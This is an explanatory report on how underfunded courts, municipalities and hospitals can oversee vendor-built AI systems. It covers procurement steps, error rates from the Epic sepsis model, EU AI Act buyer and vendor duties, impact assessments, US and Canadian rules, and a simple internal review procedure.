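# Can underfunded public bodies oversee the AI systems they buy?

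## What public bodies buy and what overseeing it involves

Courts, city governments and public hospitals increasingly use AI systems that private companies build, sell and often run on their own servers. The public body uses the system on defendants, benefit claimants or patients, and has to answer for the results. Overseeing such a system means finding out what it does, checking whether it works well enough for the people it affects, and having it corrected or withdrawn if it doesn't. That takes money and skills that many public buyers are short of.

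The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two terms that are also useful outside Europe. The *provider* is the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the body that uses the system under its own authority, here the public buyer. "Vendor" means the seller, which is usually also the provider.

Nobody has a complete count of how much AI governments buy. The US federal government keeps one of the more detailed lists. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Agencies stated who built the system in fewer than half of the entries. Where they did, contractors had worked on 72% of the systems already in operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure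 Accountable Use* (2026) identified more than 1,000 state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah alone. In an older set of about 600 state contracts, the median value was about $1 million. In England, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 95% of responding councils were using or exploring AI, and 68% of those were paying outside suppliers or preparing to. Only a third of councils responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

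Some large public bodies build their own AI systems. New York City's child welfare agency trained a model, without a vendor, on about 815,000 past observations to select which investigations its quality reviewers should look at. Few places have the staff or the records to do this. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees across seven US cities. Five of those cities could not develop AI themselves, even though the sample leaned towards large cities.

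### Three buyers

A small trial court with a few judges and no technical staff beyond IT support might buy a risk score, which estimates from a defendant's record how likely that person is to offend again. Or it might buy a drafting tool, which reads the filings in a case and produces a research memo or a draft ruling. Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) reported that Florida's 14th Circuit Court is trying out AI tools on old and active cases; its chief judge described starting from a draft and adding facts and case law. Such tools can be cheap. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) found that the court in Riverside County had a $10,000 agreement to test a drafting tool from the start-up Learned Hand, while Los Angeles had a contract for roughly $314,000. Learned Hand builds its product on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI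 and Google, so a court that wants to know why a draft went wrong may have to ask a vendor that did not make the underlying model. The company told CalMatters that it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026.

A municipality might buy a chatbot to answer residents' questions, or a model that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent, so that investigators know which to check first. New York's youth department has a chatbot that handles about 2,100 requests a day and runs on Microsoft software, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). It gives preset answers, so it can pick the wrong answer but cannot make one up. A fraud model is harder for the public to monitor, because people can recognize a silly reply from a chatbot, but a claimant may never learn that a model moved their file to the top of an investigator's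 pile.

The public hospital has a deterioration alert, software that reads a patient's measurements and warns staff when the patient may be about to get much worse. The best-studied example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, by Epic's count, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Because the alert comes inside the records system, a hospital can get it without ever inviting bids for a sepsis model.

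### How a purchase runs

Public procurement is how governments acquire goods and services from outside. The same old rules cover school buses, pencils and AI. Johnson and colleagues found that full competitive purchases followed roughly the same steps in all the cities they studied. A department states a need, and the city publishes a solicitation, often called a *request for proposals*, that describes what it wants and invites vendors to bid. Staff then score the bids. In one city, ten evaluators each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. The city then picks a winner and negotiates a contract, which in some places the city council must approve. After that, someone has to manage the contract, which includes dealing with faults and deciding whether to renew. Many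 AI purchases skip some of these steps, for example because the product is free or costs too little to require a competition.

This sequence makes oversight harder because the buyer commits to a contract before it learns much about the system. Cities had to sign before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and until then they mostly saw the vendor's sales demonstration. Several employees told the researchers that, once harms appeared, they regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. The usual criteria for reviewing software don't help much either. Reviewers who use them check security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but assume that the program does what its makers designed it to do. That assumption may not hold for a predictive model.

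Two ways of closing the gap come up often. *Audit access* is a contractual or legal right to obtain the documents, outputs, logs or model access needed to examine a system. *Local evaluation* means testing the system on the buyer's own data and population. A buyer can sometimes do a local evaluation with very little audit access. For example, a hospital that keeps a system's alerts and the patients' eventual diagnoses can compare them without seeing any of the vendor's code.

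### Reading the error figures

That comparison comes down to four counts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's second version at four US health systems. One was MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital, meaning one that treats many patients with little or no insurance. At each site the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Applying MetroHealth's published rates to 10,000 hospital visits gives this:

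| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

The 393 are *false positives*, alerts for patients who did not have sepsis. The 72 are *false negatives*, cases the model missed. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 108 out of 180, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition for whom it correctly raises no alert, here 96%. Bedside staff will care more about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct. In the table it is 108 out of 501, about 22%; Wong and colleagues reported 20%, and the difference comes from rounding in the published rates. Roughly four out of five alerts are false alarms, despite the high specificity, because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by more than fifty to one.

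The table also shows why a buyer should distrust a claim of "accuracy" on its own. The model is right in 9,535 of the 10,000 visits, or 95%, but a model that never raised an alert would be right in 98%.

Lowering the threshold would catch more cases and raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who suffers it, so technical facts alone can't settle it. A false positive on a hospital ward takes up staff time and makes staff less patient with the next alert. A false positive from a fraud model can lead to an investigation of a family that did nothing wrong, and one from a court's risk score can lead to time in jail. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. CalMatters cites an analysis which found that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, was more likely to label Black people as future offenders than white people with similar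 records.

A model is well *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens. Among people given a 20% risk, about 20% should go on to have the outcome. A model can rank people correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts twice the true risk for everyone. Poor calibration matters when a judge or doctor reads the number as a probability.

None of these figures holds reliably from one site to another. To catch 60% of cases, the sepsis model needed a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even after each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. Had Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Vendors' own figures are not always reliable either, and a hospital could not tell from Epic's brochure whether the figures for the sepsis model would hold up. A common summary measure, the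 AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of the model, but the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. For the second version, Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 held up, with the four sites measuring between 0.82 and 0.92.

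Drafting tools and generative chatbots fit the table less neatly, because an answer can be partly right, or right but with an invented citation. The buyer has to read a sample of their outputs and count the faulty ones.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A public body can have a policy, a committee and a form for every purchase and still have no real control over the systems it buys. Its oversight is meaningful if it passes four tests, none of which requires understanding how a model works internally.

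To oversee an AI system, a public body has to know it has one. New York City publishes a yearly list of tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), by the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, lists 86 of them for 2025, up from 55. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported none. Some of those agencies surely have none, but others may not have looked. Readers can't tell which from the list, because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, as state auditors noted in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). AI can also arrive without a purchase, when a vendor adds it to software the body already has.

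A public body has to be able to judge whether the system works for its own purpose and its own public. This requires getting performance statistics from the vendor and being able to interpret them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for these statistics but could not tell whether the answers were good. A judgment that was sound at the time of purchase may also become outdated. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists among agencies' concerns that a model's performance may degrade over time.

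A public body that oversees an AI system has to be able to get it changed or stopped. One city cancelled Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the product's AI notetaker. Others could not do without their office software and struggled to switch off its AI features.

A public body also has to be able to do all this before serious harm occurs. New York eventually abandoned MyCity, a chatbot it introduced in 2023, so it was evidently able to stop the system. Whether it did so in time depends on what the chatbot told people before then and what they did with the advice. The three buyers have very different amounts of time to act. A missed sepsis case can kill within hours, while a biased risk score may do its damage over years, one defendant at a time, without any single case looking odd.

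### Four kinds of shortage

"Underfunded" describes only part of the problem, because a public body can be short of specialist staff, data or bargaining power as well as money, and each shortage needs a different remedy. A larger budget would sometimes be enough. In the Local Government Association's AI survey, lack of funding was the most common barrier, named by 62% of councils.

Staffing is the easiest to quantify. In late 2024 the Local Government Association's *Local government data capacity and capability* asked English councils how many full-time posts they had in data-related roles. The median was 3 in district councils, the smaller lower-tier authorities, and 24 in larger councils. A tenth of all respondents had no data specialists. Even 3 overstates the districts' capacity to oversee AI, because the count includes information governance and performance management officers, who would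 not normally test a model. Only 21% of councils employed a data scientist. More money helps, but slowly. Brookings describes long hiring times and uncompetitive pay in the US federal government, where just under 3% of the technical jobs advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. A small body that needs a statistician for two weeks a year may do better to borrow one than to create a post.

A small council isn't necessarily less ready for AI, though. *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025* found several smaller councils well ahead of expectations and some well-resourced ones behind. It attributed much of the difference to leadership, clear strategy and disciplined governance. The study covered 208 councils, according to Eichler (2026) in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*.

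A public body may lack usable data for two reasons. Its records may be held in a supplier's system, and 42% of English councils could only occasionally get their data out of such systems in the format they needed. A contract term can fix this. The body may also have too few cases. At MetroHealth's rate, a hospital with 1,000 visits would see about 18 sepsis cases, and with so few, chance alone could shift the measured sensitivity by twenty percentage points in either direction. Spending more would not produce more cases, so the hospital would have to wait longer or pool its results with other hospitals.

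Of the things public bodies lack, bargaining power depends least on their budgets. Vendors often told the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study that basic facts about their systems were proprietary. In one city, where policy required an AI review, the IT director treated that answer as a reason not to buy, and the city dropped the purchase. In other cities, reviewers had no authority to refuse, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's own standards. Giving reviewers that authority costs almost nothing, but it does little for a hospital whose alert is part of its records system, or for a council that cannot afford to change supplier (*vendor lock-in*). Those buyers need other customers to join them in making demands of the vendor, or a law that imposes those demands.

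## Which duties the law puts on the buyer and which on the vendor

The EU AI Act imposes some of these demands on vendors, though most of the relevant rules do not apply until December 2027. It also gives public buyers duties. Both sets of duties apply mainly to *high-risk systems*, which face extra rules because of what people use them for. Some are stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as software that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit or helps a judge apply the law. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

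The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules and easing some of them. It left the basic division of duties unchanged, with the provider responsible for how the system is built and the deployer for how it is used.

The municipality's benefits model and the court's drafting tool probably both belong on the Annex III list. The hospital's deterioration alert is more likely to count as a medical device, in which case it would have a later deadline and no impact assessment would be required. A chatbot that only answers residents' questions is usually not high-risk, but its provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The amendments did not postpone that duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission's *Draft Commission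 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can help with borderline cases, but will not be binding even once final.

The vendor is the first to decide whether a system is high-risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) explains that a vendor may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, write down its reasons and skip the high-risk rules. The buyer's high-risk duties then no longer apply either. The vendor still has to register the system, and national authorities can ask for its reasoning. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for the exemption, which should rule it out for most fraud scores.

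### What each side has to do

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must make it meet the Act's technical requirements, including those on risk management, training data, accuracy and the design of human oversight. It must also run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that it meets the requirements. After the sale, the provider must correct faults. It must also prove that the system complies if a national authority gives reasons for asking. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended, does not require the provider to prove this to the buyer. The buyer gets the instructions for use, which must cover the foreseeable risks to fundamental rights that the provider has identified.

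The deployer has fewer duties than the vendor. The table below follows *Article 26*, the European Commission's page on the deployer's duties. The right-hand column is a judgement about what each duty takes to carry out, because the Act does not sort the duties this way.

| The buyer must | What this takes |
|---|---|
| Use the system as the vendor's instructions describe | Organisation |
| Assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it | Organisation, and enough training to recognise a bad output |
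| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where it controls them | Technical skill |
| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk | Technical skill to detect slow problems, organisation to act on them |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Organisation |
| Tell staff before using the system in their workplace | Organisation |
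| Register its use, and refuse any system missing from the EU database | Organisation |
| Use the vendor's information in its data protection impact assessment | Legal knowledge and some technical skill |
| Tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them | Organisation |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Organisation |

A small municipality could handle most of these duties with a caseworker, a records officer and someone to read the instructions. The registration check takes minutes and gives even the weakest buyer a legal reason to refuse a product.

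The two technical duties are harder, and the Act limits them in ways that matter to a buyer whose vendor hosts everything. The buyer has to check input data and keep logs only when it controls them. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the vendor has to keep them, but Article 26 does not entitle the buyer to a copy. The buyer monitors the system according to the vendor's instructions for use, so if the instructions are thin, the monitoring will probably be thin too. A buyer that wants more has to get it into the contract.

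The amendments loosened a separate duty to train staff. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. A buyer of a high-risk system gains little from this change, because Article 26 still requires the buyer to assign oversight to competent, trained people.

Another change could help buyers test for discrimination. To find out whether a fraud model wrongly flags one ethnic group more than others, a municipality needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. The new Article 4a allows, but does not require, deployers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One of its conditions is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would make it hard for a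 municipality without a data scientist to have an outsider do the testing.

### How a buyer becomes the provider

A buyer can take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Article 25 treats it as the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

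It then owes everything in Article 16, including the conformity assessment, which few small bodies could manage.

The naming rule could apply to a council that launches a vendor's benefits tool under its own brand, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A hospital probably remains a deployer if it adjusts an alert threshold within the range the vendor allowed for, but it may not if it retrains the model on its own patients' data without the vendor.

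Of the ways a buyer can become a provider, changing the system's purpose is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a court's office software comes with a general-purpose assistant, and the court's IT officer sets it up with templates and case files to draft rulings. The assistant was not high-risk when the court bought it, but it may be now, and the court may be its provider. It is less clear whether one judge pasting a file into a chatbot has the same effect. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) still described that guidance as forthcoming.

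The original vendor has to help the new provider. Since July 2026 this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing, and a vendor that refuses can be fined. But a vendor doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the court with a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. The new access rights also don't apply to a buyer that remains a deployer.

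### The impact assessment for a benefits model

Article 27 requires a public body to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses any system on the Annex III list, except systems in critical infrastructure. The requirement does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a hospital buying a deterioration alert would normally not have to do an assessment.

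Suppose a municipality receives 8,000 benefit claims a year, and its investigators have time to check 400. It wants to buy a model that ranks the claims by risk of fraud. The assessment has six elements.

1. **The process.** The municipality describes where the ranking enters its work and what happens next. It should include whether a family keeps receiving money while an investigator has its file. A caseworker can write this.
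2. **Period and frequency.** The model will rank new claims every Monday for the two years of the contract.
3. **The people affected.** These are the claimants, but also the partners and children who live on the benefit. The municipality should name groups whose records look odd for innocent reasons, such as people with irregular working hours. Caseworkers are likely to know more about this than the vendor.
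4. **The specific risks of harm.** Suppose the vendor's figures imply that one in four flagged claims is fraudulent. Then 300 of the 400 households under investigation have done nothing wrong. The municipality needs to know whether those 300 come disproportionately from the groups it has just named, and the vendor, having tested the model somewhere else, may not know. This element needs technical skill.
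5. **Human oversight.** The municipality states who reviews the flagged claims and how, following the vendor's instructions. It should also say how long reviewers get for each file and whether they can dismiss a flag, because having a person in the process does not by itself ensure real scrutiny.
6. **What happens if harm occurs.** The municipality names who can switch the model off, where claimants can complain and how it will repay money it wrongly withheld.

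Only the fourth element clearly requires someone who can interpret error rates. The others depend on it, because a municipality cannot plan for harms it hasn't identified.

The municipality then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the municipality to get the authority's approval to use the system, or to test the model. Gill-Pedro notes that critics have faulted the article for not requiring meaningful engagement with the people concerned. A municipality could fill in the fourth element by copying the vendor's list of risks.

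Standard forms may make the assessment easier to write. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a draft questionnaire to comments until 15 January 2027 and invited deployers of different sizes to try it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool. Catalonia's data protection authority already offers a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. But forms can also be daunting. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the assessment with the one that data protection law requires, is 64 pages long.

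### How much of it a buyer can borrow

In similar cases, the Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment or on one that the provider has carried out. Since July 2026 the deployer may also include or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. If something changes during use, it has to update the fundamental rights assessment.

The provider will usually have an assessment that the deployer can draw on. Gill-Pedro points out that providers must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights as part of their risk management, and calls the result an implicit fundamental rights impact assessment. Gill-Pedro argues that this duty differs in nature from the deployer's, though the two look much alike on paper, because the provider's duties exist largely so that AI products can circulate freely in the EU market, while the deployer's assessment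 lets a public authority decide whether it should use the product at all.

A vendor can describe how its model tends to fail, which helps with the fourth element, but it cannot know how a particular municipality handles a flagged claim, who lives there or who answers complaints. Another municipality might, if it runs the same model under the same benefit rules, so ten small municipalities could sensibly write most of one assessment together. They would still need to check whether the error rates hold in each place. Hospitals needed very different thresholds for the Epic sepsis model, so "similar" should probably mean more than having bought the same product.

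Gill-Pedro also argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a public authority may demand a more thorough assessment than the Act requires, or decide against using a system, and the vendor could not challenge either decision under EU market rules. This is a scholar's interpretation, not a court ruling. If it is right, small buyers have more legal freedom to refuse a system than they may realise.

### Evidence from Canada and Brazil

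No one yet knows how well the EU's assessments will work, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. The closest evidence comes from governments that adopted similar checklists earlier. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined Canada's directive on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum checklist that several countries have adapted. They spoke to officials who had seen such checklists in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also had a Harvard machine learning lab look for ways to obey the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose.

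They mainly concluded that the technical parts work as reminders for experts and do not turn a generalist into one. They compared these parts to a pilot's checklist, which does not enable a passenger to fly the plane. Canada's directive, for example, requires testing for unintended bias in data. Suppose a vendor reports that its reoffending score is wrong about 100 of 1,000 white defendants and 100 of 1,000 Black defendants. The score is 90% accurate for both groups, but it is discriminatory if most of the errors about Black defendants label them high risk and most of the errors about white defendants label them low risk. A procurement officer who does not know to ask which way the errors go could reasonably take the equal error rates as proof of equal treatment.

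The lab found that most ways around the checklist relied on reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor might say that its algorithm is too complex to explain, when a simpler model would often be just as accurate. Or it might report the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data, but not how many had weak immune systems. Zick and colleagues warn that without an expert, an assessment may check only whether the vendor's answer is plausible. The fourth element of the EU assessment has the same weakness.

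Specialist units in some of the governments did not solve the problem either. Officials said it was hard to get agencies to consult them. The units had time for outreach because agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year. Some agencies did not know that they had to complete a checklist, or that one existed.

A government attorney told the researchers that public bodies in Brazil developed most of their AI in-house, so the checklist, which was tied to purchasing, often did not apply. The EU assessment does not have this gap because it applies to a system's first use, however the body acquired it and however little it paid. It can still be hard to tell whether a system is risky enough to need an assessment, which one official said was the question agencies asked most often.

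This evidence comes from conversations and one laboratory exercise. It shows ways assessments fail, but not how often they fail or how often they change a decision. It also comes mostly from national governments, which can call on more experts than a small town can.

### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties in Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

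Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, when both vendor and buyer must comply whether or not the design has changed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the 2030 deadline as covering any type of AI system that public authorities use, but the Regulation limits it to high-risk ones.

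The exemption applies to the model rather than to each sale, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling the same unchanged design. A municipality could sign a contract in March 2029 for a benefits model that first went on sale in 2026, and neither side would have to meet the high-risk rules for another 17 months. A buyer should ask when the model first went on the EU market and what has changed since. The answer may be disputable, since vendors update software constantly and have a reason to call each update minor. It is also unclear how Article 27, which applies to a system's first use, will work in 2030 for a model that a council has been running for years.

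### Relief for small companies and small public bodies

The Act lets small companies submit technical documentation on a simplified form, sets lower caps on their fines and gives them priority access to some of the regulators' supervised testing schemes. Small and medium-sized companies can also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. In July 2026 the EU extended many of these allowances to "small mid-caps", which, according to Orrick's summary, have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

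Small public bodies get almost nothing comparable. A town with 20 employees has the same duties under Articles 26 and 27 as a capital city. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes guidelines on the Act, but the guidelines do not change the duties. The impact assessment template and the softer literacy rule will help small bodies along with everyone else. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, which may reduce the penalty for failing to comply but does not make compliance easier.

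The difference is greatest when a town becomes a provider, for example by turning a general-purpose assistant into a benefits tool. The town could not use the simplified documentation form available to a start-up selling a similar tool, because the form is for companies. The only allowance the town would get for its size is one that applies to every provider, which is that its quality management system has to be proportionate to the size of its organisation.

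One argument for this asymmetry is that a false fraud accusation based on a model's output harms a claimant just as much in a small town as in a large one, so weaker protection for small-town residents would be hard to justify. But this is a reason to help small bodies with the work, and the Act provides little help beyond forms and guidance.

### The United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal law that puts duties like those in Article 16 on AI vendors. The federal government regulates its own agencies and binds vendors through contracts. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda. M-25-21, on using AI, covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators,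 arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and after that were to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements unless they obtained a waiver. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires agencies to guard against vendor lock-in and to prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

On paper, M-25-21 requires more of the buyer than the EU Act does, because it makes testing before deployment compulsory. It is also easier to undo, since a later administration could replace both memoranda without a vote in Congress. They replaced a pair that the previous administration issued in 2024, so agencies and vendors need to check the current text. Neither memorandum binds states, cities or state courts.

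State laws fill some of the gap. Zick and colleagues mention a 2023 Connecticut law that added scrutiny to state purchases of AI. It requires a yearly inventory of the AI systems state agencies use, and policies for assessing a system's likely impact before an agency introduces it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and bans government social scoring. Agencies need little technical skill to meet the Texas duties. Connecticut's impact assessments require more, but only state agencies have to do them, not towns.

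Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019 and last revised in 2025, applies to federal departments. A department must answer a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more demanding outside review and a human making the final decision. The department must also keep the right to access and test any proprietary software in the system, a right the EU Act does not give an ordinary deployer. A Canadian city that bought a fraud model would have none of these duties unless its province or its own council imposed them.

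## Setting up a review that every AI purchase must pass

A town, court or hospital can impose some of these duties on itself by requiring a named person to review each AI system before anyone starts using it. Applying the rule to the systems that matter is harder, because most checks on public purchasing depend on price, and AI is often cheap or free.

### How AI gets in without a review

In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could spend up to a set amount at their own discretion, using a government payment card. A procurement director explained that these thresholds use price to sort purchases by risk. This makes much less sense for AI than for office furniture, where the main thing a city can lose is its money. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and an IT leader in another said the city had little way even to see what departments were buying below the threshold.

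A free tool doesn't show up in the accounts. The same IT leader recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and worried that it could give away residents' information.

Donated systems can be far more consequential. The New Orleans police used predictive policing software from Palantir to decide where to send officers, and the public found out only in 2018. Johnson, Silva and Heidari explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (2025) that Palantir had given the city the software, so the deal did not trigger the usual requirement for council debate and approval. Key officials and council members did not know it existed.

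*Cooperative purchasing*, also called piggybacking, means buying under a contract that another public body has already negotiated. It saves a small body the cost of running its own competition, but the buyer usually accepts the other body's terms unchanged.

AI features that vendors add to existing software bypass the review too. Six of the 19 employees in the study had struggled to turn such features off, and two said vendors had refused to let the city opt out of new ones.

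Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal bidding process. They base this on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases. Still, a review that starts only when a city publishes a request for proposals will miss a lot of the AI that cities acquire.

### What the city employees reported

The researchers interviewed the employees between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and compared their accounts with the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and templates. They started with their own contacts in four cities, who led them to three more cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. Most of the 19 worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers did not interview vendors or residents, so the complaints about vendors come only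 from city employees.

The study probably makes the situation look better than it is for small public bodies. Employees in the smaller cities were less likely to know about the networks and templates that others relied on, and cities with nobody working on AI would have been unlikely to be in the sample. The findings also reflect conditions in early 2024, when several cities were doing their first AI risk assessments.

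Vendors cited intellectual property even to avoid filling in the AI FactSheet, a standard set of questions that US local governments put to AI vendors. Cities often could not see the model or its training data. Some vendors also refused to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups. The last two refusals are harder to excuse, since a vendor can answer both questions without revealing how its model works. After signing contracts, some cities could not get data the system had collected on their own staff or residents.

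By contrast, one vendor of autonomous drone technology was open about the technology's limitations, and the city kept the drones out of places where they would have been inaccurate.

The employees disagreed about who should evaluate a system after launch. Vendors often provided no evaluations at that stage, and four employees said their cities had done their own. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them, so staff developed their own measures. Another official welcomed doing evaluations because they guarded against selective reporting by the vendor and taught staff something about AI. But seven employees thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job.

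Both camps have a point, because a vendor has little reason to publish a bad result about its own product, and a town with one IT officer may have nobody who can evaluate the product well. Johnson and colleagues think public employees should do most of the evaluation, because they are better placed to represent residents, and that governments should build the capacity for it. That is more realistic for a city of half a million than for a small court. But a small court can decide who will evaluate a system before approving it. If neither the vendor nor the court will commit to measuring whether the system works, the reviewer has a good reason to reject it.

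### Refusing and advising

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review. They differed in whether the reviewer could stop a purchase.

One city dropped a purchase because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary, an answer the city's review policy classed as unacceptable. The city council had adopted that policy. The director who made the decision valued it mainly because it gave leverage over colleagues and vendors, who could not treat the review as one official's preference. Elsewhere, some reviewers could only advise, and in another city departments such as the police and the schools did not have to consult IT.

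This is a single case, and nobody has measured whether cities with a binding review end up with better systems. But the case is useful for a body without experts, because the director did not need to judge whether the model was any good. The director only had to recognise that the vendor had declined to provide what the policy required, which anyone can do.

A power to refuse has drawbacks. If the review is slow or the reviewer is overcautious, staff will be tempted to secretly use free tools. A reviewer with no technical help may also turn down a good system or approve a bad one that comes with polished paperwork. And the power is weak when the body can't reject the product, such as when a hospital's alert is part of its records system. The reviewer may still be able to refuse to switch the alert on, or limit the wards that use it.

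### A procedure for a small body

*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) gives local governments guidance based on the interviews. A small body could combine several of the practices it describes into a five-part procedure.

Anyone who wants to use new software fills in a one-page intake form, whatever the price, including for free tools, donations, pilots and purchases under another body's contract. The form covers what the software is for, whose data goes into it and whether its output will influence a decision about a person. One city added a checkbox for AI to its existing purchasing software. Another requires staff to submit a ticket to IT before using any AI system for work, but keeps a list of approved tools that need no further review. The form should have a "don't know" option for AI, and the reviewer should check those requests too, because the requester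 may not know what the product contains. The finance officer can help enforce the rule by declining to pay for software that has no form. This check will miss free tools, so for those the body depends on staff knowing the rule and not finding it too annoying to follow.

To sort purchases by risk, the GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments that shares AI templates, suggests asking whether the people affected can opt out and how badly the system could harm them. People who claim benefits cannot opt out of a fraud ranking, and a false flag could cost them their income, so the ranking needs a full review, while a tool that suggests grammar corrections does not. A chatbot for residents may be low-risk, but only if they can phone instead and somebody answers. In the EU, the reviewer should also check whether the use is on the Annex III list.

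The approval should name the use as well as the product, since a court might buy an assistant to tidy up minutes and later have it draft rulings. It should also give a reason for the risk level. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) followed 272 federal uses of AI that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 44 of them were no longer in the top risk category, so agencies did not have to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Some of these changes may have been justified, because the government had since revised its categories. The public can't tell which, because most of the entries had no explanation or only a stock sentence.

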